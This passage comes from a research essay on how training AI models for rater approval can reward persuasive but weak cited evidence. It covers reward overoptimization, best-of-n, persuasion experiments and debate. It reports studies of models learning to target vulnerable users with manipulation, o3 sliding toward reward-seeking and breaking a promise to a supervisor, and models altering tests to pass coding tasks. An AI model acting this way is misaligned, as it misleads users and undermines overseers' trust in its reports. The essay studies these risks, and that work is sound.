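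With thousands of samples, V would rise again in this example, because the reward model could select the best-supported of many equally impressive answers. V does not recover if S has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Larger samples then keep producing more extreme surpluses, which outweigh any difference in support.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns average true value to where it started. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, true value keeps rising. In the two open reward models they examined, most score distributions looked light-tailed and one was ambiguous. These measurements used random text and ordinary chatbot output, so they are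 a poor guide to web evidence, where a few pages may be far more persuasive than the rest.

Light-tailed rating errors can still limit true value if the errors depend on that value. In a case like one Kwa and colleagues describe, raters judge very good and very bad evidence perfectly but make large unbiased errors about evidence within one point of the average. The highest scores then go to middling evidence that raters happened to overrate, and verified support ends up no more than one point above average, however hard the system selects.

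The effect of optimization also depends on how common the overrated answers are at the start. In a numerical example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the score overrated outputs that were initially rare. As n grew, best-of-n first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowered it towards 0.10. When the score overrated a different output, the true reward fell from the start.

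### Overoptimization experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provided the first detailed measurements of the rise and fall. For best-of-n, the gain according to its "gold" reward model, which stood in for human raters, followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

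Best-of-n moves away from the starting policy slowly as n grows, because its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for 64 samples. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at about 150 samples, but the gain would not vanish until about 24 million. Reinforcement learning is not slowed in this way, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced.

Larger reward models, and reward models trained on more comparisons, withstood optimization better. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons judged by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and selected from up to 8,192 responses. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity,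 the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%.

The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues randomly flipped a third of the labels. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons, but with more comparisons the reward model would more accurately learn any preference that raters share, such as a liking for striking results from small trials.

Reddy and Karmakar used best-of-n sampling to find short programs that turned given inputs into given outputs, and compared a sound verifier with a learned one. The sound verifier ran each program, while the learned verifier scored it from surface features such as which operations it used. With one sample, the program passed 8% of the tests on average. With 2,048 samples, the sound verifier's choice passed 83%. The learned verifier's choices improved until about 512 samples, then fell to 10% at 2,048,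 although the scores it gave them kept rising.

This collapse did not recur in a larger test with about ten billion possible programs. A weak learned verifier levelled off at 18–19%, while a stronger one reached 36% at 4,096 samples and was still improving. The stronger verifier still achieved only 59% of what the sound one did. The experiment therefore supports the weak conclusion more consistently than the strong one.

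The researchers also asked two Claude models to judge code without running it. When the number of samples rose from 2 to 32 on one set of problems, the test score of the weaker judge's choices fell from 84% to 73% of the best available score. The stronger judge's decline, from 86% to 82%, was not statistically significant.

They then looked for the most overrated program among 32 ordinary attempts at each problem. On average, the weaker judge scored that program 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, even though no model had tried to deceive it. This is a worst case, because best-of-n may not choose the most overrated program, but it shows how much error a modest pool of honest attempts can contain. They tried to compare this with deliberate deception but could not, because a model told to write subtly wrong code mostly wrote correct code.

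Training on rubric rewards can also make the true score rise and then fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical experiment in which the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science experiment, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

### What the WebGPT and GopherCite curves measured

The early systems for citing evidence also improved with selection, but their developers measured the improvement by rater approval. The 68% preference for WebGPT's best-of-64 answers corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points on the reward model's scale. Nakano and colleagues found that a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, predicted the raters' preferences well from 4 samples to 64, so there was little sign that the reward model had stopped predicting raters by 64 samples.

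In GopherCite, selection helped most when the model had not been trained with reinforcement learning. On short factual questions, best-of-64 selection raised approval by 30 points without that training, but by only 14 points, from 61% to 75%, after it. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, which left less to choose from. Drawing more samples also brought diminishing returns. On the longer ELI5 questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning gave fewer plausible answers as the number of samples increased, possibly because selection was starting to favor answers that the reward model overrated.

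Neither team had experts check the sources behind the answers at each number of samples, so the curves are compatible with verified support rising by 1.05 points or falling by 0.29, as in the two cases above. WebGPT's truthfulness test changed the model's size along with the number of samples, so it can't isolate the effect of selection, and GopherCite's test used only best-of-16. Nakano and colleagues did not directly test how often WebGPT invented facts, because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot.

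### How a larger pool makes false claims easier to support

Selecting among 64 answers has a limited effect if they all draw on the same few pages. Suppose one page in 1,000 convincingly supports a particular false claim. If the policy looks at k random pages, the chance that it finds at least one such page is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵏ

If one page in 1,000 is unusually persuasive, the chance of finding at least one is about 1% in 10 pages, 10% in 100 and 63% in 1,000. That chance rises more than sixtyfold between 10 pages and 1,000, while the expected maximum of the same number of draws from a normal distribution only about doubles.

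Searching more pages also helps the policy find more evidence for true claims. If one page in 20 convincingly supports the true answer, a search of 10 pages finds one 40% of the time, which makes convincing support about 40 times as likely for the true answer as for the false one. A search of 1,000 pages almost always finds support for the true answer, but the ratio drops to 1.6, so a convincing page is a much weaker sign that the answer is right. A rater who sees only the final citations usually can't tell how many pages the policy searched. Readers have the same problem when they see three favourable studies without knowing they were picked from twenty.

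Search results depend on the query, so they are not a random sample of pages. A policy that searches for "benefits of standing desks" will see a larger share of favourable pages than one that searches for "standing desk trials". If one-sided wording raises the share of suitable pages from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the policy needs only 100 pages, instead of 1,000, for a 63% chance of finding one. But many web pages repeat the same material, so 1,000 pages may provide far fewer than 1,000 independent chances.

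WebGPT could take up to 100 browsing actions for each answer, so best-of-64 allowed up to 6,400 actions per question. Suppose a fifth of those actions opened a new page, and one page in a thousand was persuasive. One attempt would cover 20 pages and have a 2% chance of finding a persuasive page, while 64 attempts with no pages in common would cover 1,280 pages and have a 72% chance. The reward model would then only have to rate the page as convincing. GopherCite's extra samples widened the pool less because the system cycled through a fixed set of search results, so they added sentences to quote but no new pages.

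Research agents that run for a long time can widen the pool further by rewording their searches and following links. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse, though they tested only single responses. A long search can also turn up a failed replication or a large review that a short search would have missed, but this helps only if the reward gives the agent a reason to show it.

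### What limits the effect

A KL penalty limits how far training can push the policy, but it does not separate good evidence from persuasive evidence. In the original example with independent support V and surplus S, a penalty of weight β raises V by 1/β and S by 4/β. Doubling the penalty halves both gains, so the surplus still grows four times as fast as the support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* likewise found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy.

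If scores have a heavy tail, the penalty can fail altogether. Suppose the starting policy produces an answer with a score of 10,000 once in ten million attempts. A policy that learned to produce it once in 1,000 attempts would gain 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of less than 0.01. Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist whenever the scores are heavy-tailed, but found no practical example in the reward models they tested. Limiting the range of the scores prevents this. If the reward is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, even an answer with a spectacular source scores at most 1.

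A developer could stop training when true quality peaks. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiment, true quality peaked at around step 240, but the proxy score was still rising. To find the peak for cited answers, someone would have to check the sources at intervals during training.

Some methods make best-of-n rely less on high scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses pessimistic selection, which discounts scores that may be unreliable. *Whether or Where?* (2026) reviews a method that estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is and adjusts how cautiously it selects to match. These methods can help when the reward model scores unfamiliar answers unreliably, but they are less likely to help when it correctly predicts that raters will approve of weak evidence.

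New ratings of the policy's latest answers can correct a reward model that no longer predicts raters' judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a formula in which splitting training into k rounds, with new ratings for each, adds an amount proportional to ln k to the final gold score. Going from four rounds to eight would therefore add only as much as going from one to two. In simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the benefits began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained.

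Where the new labels come from matters too. Reddy and Karmakar trained a small language model to write code under four different rewards, with one run of each:

| Source of reward | Final score from the reward | Final score when run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Reward model updated with an AI judge's labels | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Reward model updated by running 10% of programs | 0.53 | 0.40 |
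| Running every program | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With the fixed reward model, the code's true score rose to 0.62 and then collapsed. Updates from an AI judge that did not run the code prevented much of the decline, and updates from real tests prevented more. Even the model that trained on real tests throughout finished below its peak of 0.69, so reward errors may not explain the whole collapse.

For cited answers, opening the sources and looking for contrary evidence is like running a program. Asking raters to judge again how an answer looks is closer to consulting the AI judge. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes another scheme based on trusted checks, which imposes fines for reward that true quality does not justify. It finds that frequent audits reduce such reward.

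If the policy could use only 50 of the random pages in the earlier example, its chance of finding convincing support for the false claim would be about 5%. If those pages were also more reliable, with only one in 10,000 offering such support, the chance would fall to 0.5%.

GopherCite's results suggest that a narrower pool reduces the scope for selection. When the system could use only Wikipedia, best-of-64 raised approval of its answers to short factual questions from 58% to 75%, a gain of 17 points, compared with 30 points with the whole web. However, the 75% is within the margin of error of the 80% that the system reached with the whole web, and the raters did not check whether the support was sound. Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of trusted sources would be enough. Even Wikipedia contains errors and bias, and no list could cover every claim that people want to ask about.

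## How a model learns what raters find convincing

A large evidence pool raises approval only if training can pick out the passages that raters like. A training process can model its raters at three levels:

- **Habit.** The policy has no picture of the rater. Reward alone makes some ways of showing evidence more common.
- **Prediction.** A reward model predicts which answers raters will approve, and developers optimize the policy against it.
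- **Representation.** The policy itself represents its grader or user and adapts its evidence to them.

One system can combine all three.

### Habits without a picture of the rater

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers quote an exact figure. Raters approve of 70% of these answers and 50% of the others. If the developer trains the policy to imitate only its approved answers, the share with an exact figure rises to

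(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 26%

After ten such rounds it reaches about 88%.

Raters may not even care about figures. Perhaps they like short answers, and answers with figures happen to be shorter. The share still rises in the same way, because it depends only on how approval varies with the trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies such side effects with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

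change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + transmission

z is the amount of the trait in an answer, w is how strongly training favours that answer, and w̄ is the average of w. Transmission covers changes in the trait itself, such as when offspring differ from their parents. In the example, the covariance is 0.032 and w̄ is 0.54, which gives the rise of about 6 points.

The researchers tested the equation on a language model rewarded for correct answers to school mathematics problems. They tracked features (patterns of activity) at the network's twelfth layer. Training changed only the later layers, so the same text always produced the same feature values, and their averages could change only if the model wrote different texts. Over 20 training steps, the equation accurately accounted for the changes in these averages, even though the reward never measured the features.

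A model can also learn different habits for different kinds of questions. In the theory of *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), the frequency of a learned behaviour in each situation converges to how often people reward it there. If people rewarded personal stories 70% of the time in answers about mattresses and never in answers about medicines, the model would eventually use them at those rates. A model trained to maximize reward can go further and use stories in nearly every answer about mattresses.

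Reward cannot reinforce a behavior that the policy never shows, and training may suppress one that it rarely shows. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes agents in a game where a familiar key usually works but a hammer is sometimes better. When the agents switched to the hammer often enough for training to reward it, reinforcement learning closed 74–95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible policy. When they rarely switched, training cut the already small probability of using the hammer by a quarter to a half. A policy that seldom mentions contrary studies might similarly stop mentioning them, even if raters would have rewarded it for including them.

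### What a reward model adds

A reward model combines the preferences raters showed in thousands of judgments. If they often favoured exact figures in answers about health, the reward model may also give high scores to exact figures in answers about engines, even though no rater has seen those answers.

An AI grader with a rubric can play a similar role. *SciLENS* (2026) trained an agent to find and synthesise scientific evidence, using rubrics to score its work. Over about 1,200 training steps, the combined reward rose steeply and then levelled off near 80. The agent began with about 48 tool calls per task, briefly made fewer, then explored more widely before becoming more efficient. Reward therefore shaped how the agent searched as well as what it wrote. The rising reward is weak evidence that the sources became sounder, because it would also rise if the agent learned to find sources that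 suited the rubrics.

If a reward model has no information about who is rating, the best it can do is predict the average response. That average can hide large differences between raters.

### Two groups that trust different evidence

In the earlier example of the claim that standing desks ease back pain, suppose half the raters trust numbers and the other half trust personal stories. The policy can show a striking figure from one small trial, a story about one office worker, or a plain summary of many trials. The last column gives each option's chance of passing a full check. All the numbers are invented.

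| Evidence | Approval from raters who trust numbers | Approval from raters who trust stories | Average approval | Verified support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking figure | 80% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Personal story | 30% | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Plain summary | 65% | 65% | 65% | 90% |

A policy that must use one style for all raters gets the most approval with the plain summary. If it can tell the groups of raters apart, it can show figures to one group and stories to the other. Approval then rises from 65% to 85%, while verified support falls from 90% to 40%.

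The policy doesn't need to identify every rater correctly. If it guesses the right group with probability a, and the wrong evidence wins approval 35% of the time on average, its approval is

0.85a + 0.35(1 − a) = 0.35 + 0.5a

This exceeds 65% whenever a is above 60%. A question that mentions "my aching back" might be enough of a clue. Such clues are more useful when the person who asks also gives the rating, as in *Search Arena*, than when paid raters judge strangers' questions.

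In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on the reactions of simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to win positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This behavior is easy to miss, because at that rate an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of finding no vulnerable user.

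Simulated users may give clearer clues than real ones, and the experiment did not test how models choose evidence. It also did not show whether the models represented their users. A policy could learn to answer questions about "my aching back" with a story without representing the person asking. To test for such a representation, researchers have to change the policy's information about its raters without giving it new rewards.

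### Opposed beliefs about graders and users

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) designed a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

The first experiment used trivial choices in computer code, such as single or double quotation marks. Researchers trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which graders preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each set contained roughly 9,000 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described what graders and users liked but never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

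The beliefs had to conflict because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models generalized that party's preferences to the others. A model that switched to double quotation marks might then have been following users' preferences instead of the grader's. When the beliefs conflicted, the model could not satisfy both users and the grader. If the first copy used double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the 50-point gap would indicate that the model followed the grader's preferences.

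Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, all before safety training. They also tested conflicts between graders and OpenAI's leadership, and between graders and fictional European laws. On average across 14 coding evaluations, models from later stages sided more with the grader against every other party. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they were not simply becoming more responsive to the documents in general. The trend was clear on some evaluations but weak or mixed on others.

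The researchers then made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete the work. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
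|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents. Most of its 78-point gap therefore arose because it broke the promise less often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

Training that rewards cheating may strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models that learned to pass coding tasks by altering the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for one of them, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader lowered its reward in training, so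 the representation was evidently helping the model earn reward.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate them with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Its training may have produced less reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues warn that their method cannot easily distinguish these explanations when it finds no effect.

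The same design could test a policy that cites evidence. Researchers could teach one copy that graders like striking figures and users want summaries of many trials, teach another copy the reverse, and count which passages each one quotes. If the policy represented its grader, it could choose evidence to suit a new grader after reading only a description of them. It might also infer from a two-minute time limit that the grader was unlikely to open a long report. A policy that had only learned habits would need new rewards to adapt to a new grader.

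### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Their tests on several models and training procedures support the framework's account of how traits spread. They also predict, but have not yet shown, that for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

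An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, explains why variety might matter. Suppose a policy has 1,000 practice attempts. If they are all on one task, a trick specific to that task can be practiced up to 1,000 times, but if they are spread evenly over 50 tasks, each such trick can be practiced at most 20 times. The habit of working out what the grader wants could still benefit from all 1,000 attempts if practice on one task carries over to the others.

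In the model's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied training had to be before it took over. This result assumes that reward-seeking improves performance on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as specific skills do. The model also assumes, unrealistically in its author's view, that ordinary improvement at a task does not help a policy that reasons about reward. The simulations did not involve language models.

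A policy trained to give cited answers only to medical questions might learn to quote exact doses. One trained on medicine, law and consumer products would gain more from strategies that work in many subjects. These include learning what graders tend to check, but also finding large studies and noticing failed replications. The outcome depends on which kind of strategy raters reward more.

### Whether more capable policies choose worse evidence

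*SciLENS*, like WebGPT and GopherCite, directly concerns the selection of evidence. The experiments on mathematics, games, vulnerable users and coding graders are analogies that make it plausible that a policy could learn its raters' weaknesses, but they don't measure how much this would change the sources it cites.

Greater capability could also improve honest support. In the approval formula, the plain passage about standing desks had a 90% chance of surviving a check but only a 60% chance of approval on appearance. A more capable policy might search the review more carefully and find an equally sound sentence with a 90% chance of approval on appearance. Raters would approve that sentence 90% of the time however often they checked, so it would beat the original persuasive passage even if they checked only 5% of the time.

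The same policy might also find weak evidence that is more persuasive, such as a passage that always wins approval on appearance but survives a check only 30% of the time. Its approval is 1 − 0.7q, which exceeds 90% when raters check less than about 14% of the time. The threshold for the original two passages was 43%. In this example, a more capable policy makes sound evidence competitive at much lower rates of checking, but does more harm when raters check less than that.

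If the policy represents its graders, its choice of evidence may also depend on whether it expects them to check. The late o3 model kept its promise in 91% of attempts when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Similarly, a policy might choose sound evidence while it expected graders to open its sources and look for missing studies, then return to persuasive evidence once it expected no check. A policy with only habits would keep choosing sound evidence until new rewards changed those habits.

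## Whether true answers are easier to support convincingly

The true answer may be the easiest one for a policy to support convincingly. This is the basis of the main objection to the argument, which is that true claims have better evidence than false ones and raters notice the difference, so optimizing for convincing evidence also optimizes for truth.

Suppose the best available evidence wins approval 80% of the time for a true answer and 50% of the time for a competing false answer. A policy that maximizes approval will then always give the true answer. Optimization would amplify the true answer's advantage just as it amplifies the advantage of persuasive evidence.

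Optimizing rater approval favors true answers only on the questions where they have the more convincing evidence. If false answers have the more convincing evidence on 30% of questions, a fully optimized policy will give false answers to those questions, no matter how much more convincing the evidence for true answers is on average.

If true answers are easier to support convincingly, that would also do more to keep the answers correct than to keep the evidence sound. For example, if standing desks do ease back pain, the policy can give the right answer and still support it with a striking result from one small trial.

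### Sentences chosen to convince

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, tested whether right answers are easier to support. Each of their "evidence agents" was a model that selected sentences from a passage to convince another model, the judge, of an assigned answer. The agents learned to predict how much each sentence would sway the judge, without being told which answers were right. People then saw the question, the possible answers and one selected sentence, and chose an answer.

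The researchers used 100 questions from each of two sets of English exams for Chinese students, RACE and DREAM. RACE has written passages with four possible answers per question, while DREAM has dialogues with three. The table shows how often people chose the answer assigned to the agent that did best on RACE.

| Exam and assigned answer | No sentence shown | Agent's sentence shown |
|---|---|---|
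| RACE, right answer | 52.5% | 74.6% |
| RACE, wrong answer | 15.8% | 31.1% |
| DREAM, right answer | 43.3% | 77.3% |
| DREAM, wrong answer | 28.4% | 36.3% |

On RACE, the agent succeeded more than twice as often for right answers as for wrong ones. But people who saw no sentence already favoured the right answers, presumably because these were more plausible. The agent's sentence multiplied the odds of choosing a right answer by about 2.7 and of choosing a wrong one by about 2.4, so the evidence itself gave right answers only a small advantage. The advantage was much larger on DREAM, where the sentence multiplied the odds by 4.5 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones.

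These exams are a favourable setting for supporting true answers. A RACE passage in the human test had about 18 sentences and was meant to settle the question. A policy that searches the web can choose from far more sentences, and many of its questions have no such passage.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

People may also find it harder to recognise weak evidence in a long conversation than in a single sentence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, an automatic fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

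The table shows how far participants' belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100 in those experiments.

| Model | Rise after arguments for the theory | Fall after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the model raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it. But arguments against the theories produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, they moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

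Participants' ratings of the arguments are closer to the approval used to train a policy. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of arguments for the theories at 4.11 out of 5 on average, and arguments against them at 3.84. A policy trained on those ratings would have learned to promote the theories. But participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so they may have preferred the model that agreed with them.

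The instruction to argue accurately cut the misleading effect by roughly two thirds. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. The 64% figure is more relevant to a policy that must quote accurately but earns approval by supporting its answer, because the accuracy rule alone gives the policy no reason to argue against that answer.

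True statements can mislead when a model cherry-picks them or leaves out their context. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for the theories still raised belief in them by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

A fourth experiment compared newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when asked to promote it. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Truth had an advantage with GPT-5.2 because of how the model behaved, not because people were able to resist misleading arguments.

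People were more cautious about what they would share. Arguments against a theory made them much less willing to post in support of it, while arguments for it had little effect. Raters might also be more careful if they had to defend their verdicts in public, though the experiment did not test this.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results outside conspiracy theories, with questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 argued against answers in which participants had little confidence. It succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, which was not a significant difference. Across four experiments, true answers had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answers.

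Feedback helped participants recognise inaccurate models. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed consistently accurate models 67% of the time and consistently inaccurate ones 21%. Without feedback, they followed the accurate models 38% of the time and the inaccurate ones 48%. A rater who approves an answer and moves on is in a similar position to the participants without feedback.

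*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched the answers they gave before the debate. This could help or hurt the true answer, depending on whether the model's initial answer was right. The questions were subjective, though, so the experiment could not compare true and false answers.

### More information and less accuracy

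Persuasive answers might still tend to be more accurate if people respond to facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in the UK. They used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims from the conversations. Because political opinions often have no true side, the study could not directly measure whether the true side is easier to argue, but it did measure how accuracy changed as models became more persuasive.

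Facts and evidence worked better than the other strategies tested, which included storytelling and moral appeals. A prompt to provide information moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt to be persuasive. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim corresponded to another 0.30 points of persuasion.

The additional claims were less reliable. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, versus fewer than 10 with other prompts. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In two experiments with GPT-4.5, the same prompt lowered it from 70% to 56% and from 82% to 72%.

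Hackenburg and colleagues also tried best-of-n, generating at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sending the one a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. For two open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and added about 1.2 claims per conversation, but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Having the models imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not significantly increase persuasion.

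False claims were probably a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell but it did not become significantly more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that additional false claims made conversations more persuasive. Selecting for persuasiveness can therefore lower accuracy even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones.

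The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average combination made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Participants therefore received about 15.5 accurate and 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation from the most persuasive combinations, compared with 4.7 and 0.9 from the average one. A rater who judged evidence by how much true information it contained might prefer the more persuasive conversation, even though it had about seven times as many inaccurate claims.

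The number of claims also seems to explain much of AI's persuasive advantage over people. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), limiting how much information AI could deliver reduced its persuasiveness to human levels. Limiting the length of answers might therefore reduce the incentive to give dense, unreliable ones, but would also leave less room for qualifications.

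### An opponent with the same evidence

If raters cannot recognise misleading evidence by themselves, an opponent could show them what the policy left out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between people with something to gain brings out the relevant facts. They assumed the information could be verified.

A well-informed and suspicious decision maker may not need competition, because suspicion of missing evidence can make a single sender disclose everything. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for a decision maker who is poorly informed or takes evidence at face value, but it can make up for these weaknesses when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica's version of this condition is that, in each possible state of the world, some sender wants that state to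 be known.

In the earlier example, twenty studies bear on a claim. Suppose the policy is rewarded if the rater approves the claim, an opponent is rewarded if the rater rejects it, and both can show any of the studies. For a typical false claim, the policy shows the six favourable studies and the opponent shows the fourteen unfavourable ones. A rater who takes everything at face value now puts the probability that the claim is true at about 0.1%, the same as a checker who read all twenty. The rater does not need to know how many studies exist.

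This protection depends on how much evidence each side may show. If each side may show only three studies, the rater usually sees three on each side, whether the claim is true or false. The rater is no longer 93% confident in nearly every claim, but usually has to guess.

| Studies each side may show | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 80% |
| 10 | 97% |

If each side can present ten studies, the rater can tell which side has the majority, and so does as well as someone who reads all twenty. If each side can present only three, the rater does no better than when one side presents three favourable studies unopposed, but is falsely confident much less often.

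The opponent also needs to be able to find enough of the evidence. If it finds only seven of the fourteen unfavourable studies, a rater who sees all six favourable ones will think the false claim has a 30% chance of being true. If it finds only five, that estimate rises to 70%. An opponent with a weaker search tool could therefore leave the rater wrongly believing that both sides had a fair hearing.

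One study can sometimes be enough to decide a question, although these examples treat all studies as equally informative. If GopherCite cites a study that other researchers failed to replicate, an opponent might need to quote only one large failed replication. Short exchanges should therefore work better when evidence has a specific flaw than when the rater has to weigh many studies.

### Debate with verified quotations

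Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a similar contest for AI systems in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than they do judges which is right. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, training systems to win debates should reward honest arguments.

In 2019, Perez and colleagues tested how well people answered RACE questions after seeing about three sentences selected by competing agents. They answered 73% correctly, compared with 82% when they read the whole passage and 53% when they read none of it. However, a simple method that selected sentences resembling the question achieved 70%, so most of the benefit may have come from seeing relevant sentences and only a little from the competition.

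Later experiments used longer arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. One debater defended the right answer to a question about the story, and the other defended a wrong one. Both could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as exact. For comparison, some judges heard only one advocate, a "consultant", whom the researchers assigned the right answer half the time.

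In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of stories, with language models as debaters. The judges, some human and some AI, were told to trust only verified quotations.

| Experiment | Correct with a single advocate | Correct with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | 74% | 84% |
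| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and human judges | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and judges | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then used best-of-n and other methods to make the AI advocates more persuasive. With a single advocate, accuracy fell because advocates for wrong answers became relatively more convincing. With two opposing advocates, accuracy rose because debaters for right answers gained the larger advantage. Both setups used quotations from the same kind of stories, so the results suggest that selecting for persuasiveness can favour right or wrong answers depending on whether an opponent can reply.

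The single-advocate experiment may exaggerate the risk from cited answers. It assigns the advocate the wrong answer half the time, but a policy that can choose its answer, and can usually make a more convincing case for the right one, would argue for wrong answers less often. The result is still evidence against relying on true answers to be more convincing when only one side presents evidence.

The errors that Michael and colleagues examined suggest why debate helped. In 52% of the mistakes with a single human advocate, the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Better debaters should make such omissions less common, but a better single advocate could obscure the evidence even more. Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and a single advocate when GPT-4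 argued instead of humans, possibly because GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at argument or deception.

### When an opponent helps

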